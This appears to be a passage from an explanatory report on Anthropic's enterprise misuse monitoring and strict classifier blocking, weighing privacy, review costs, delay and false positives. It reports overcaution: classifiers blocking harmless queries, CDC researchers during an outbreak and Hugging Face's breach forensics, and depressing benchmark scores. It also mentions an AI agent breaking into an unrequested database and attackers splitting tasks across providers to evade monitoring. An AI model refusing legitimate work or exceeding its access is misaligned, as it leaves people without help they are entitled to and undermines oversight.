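Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that staff at Anthropic and its cloud partners cannot read the conversations, and that neither company keeps a copy once the data is in the customer's storage. Anthropic also does not train models or classifiers on the conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud provider runs the monitoring itself. The Stack points out that the customer must still store data that automated systems can read, so the arrangement is less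 private than discarding the data at once. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August.

EFS suits cases where the customer is honest and someone else causes the trouble, such as a thief with stolen credentials, a dishonest employee or an AI agent that breaks into a database nobody asked it to touch. It works much less well when the customer is dishonest, because a warning about a company like the one behind the 100,000 violations would go to that company's own staff. Anthropic offers EFS only to eligible organisations, which should reduce this risk. The records also have gaps, since a person can divide a task between Claude and another company's model, and then neither provider has a record of the whole task.

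Anthropic's announcement gives no detection or false-positive rate for EFS, so it is too early to judge how well it finds divided tasks.

### Privacy, review and delay against blocked answers

Monitoring doesn't change the answers honest users get, but it means inspecting everyone's conversations to find a few offenders. Under EFS, customers must provide the staff to review alerts, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. They also pay for the storage. A large bank can handle the work and expense more easily than a small firm with no security team.

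The most serious drawback of this monitoring is delay. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, after the attackers had begun using Claude. The attackers in an espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in 2025 had already tried to break into about thirty organisations. Suspending an account can protect a fraudster's next victim, but it cannot take back weapon instructions that the model has already given.

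For the most dangerous subjects, Anthropic blocks requests immediately and accepts more false alarms. Its classifiers block a band of harmless and low-risk requests, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, to be surer of catching the harmful ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that when they did, they passed the query to a weaker model. Some of those queries were plainly harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a case where asking what protein is triggered the safeguards.

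Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, but Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical work at a computer's command line. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Exam questions would probably not have revealed this gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but the company expects the classifiers to continue blocking some harmless uses.

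An average rate also gives little information about who gets blocked. Constantin reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. In July 2026, a cloud model refused to analyse forensic data for the AI company Hugging Face during a security breach, which Cisco Talos cites as an example of a "safety penalty". Both groups had strong reasons to ask and needed answers quickly. Flagging their requests for later review instead of blocking them would have let them continue.

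The September threat report offers a little evidence that strict blocking works. Only one of its misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, and that was illicit distillation, in which someone uses one model's answers to train another. But Fable 5 came out in June, so attackers had much less time to misuse it than they had to misuse older models.

Checking who the user is can reduce both kinds of drawback. Anthropic gives vetted people and organisations access to Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. For self-assessment, an administrator can add a note to the instruction saying that a customer has permission to test a particular system, so that Claude flags only attacks on other targets. Vetting gives real users a verified purpose, which the simulated users in CarryOnBench had by design. But it takes time, and someone who needs only one answer is unlikely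 to apply.
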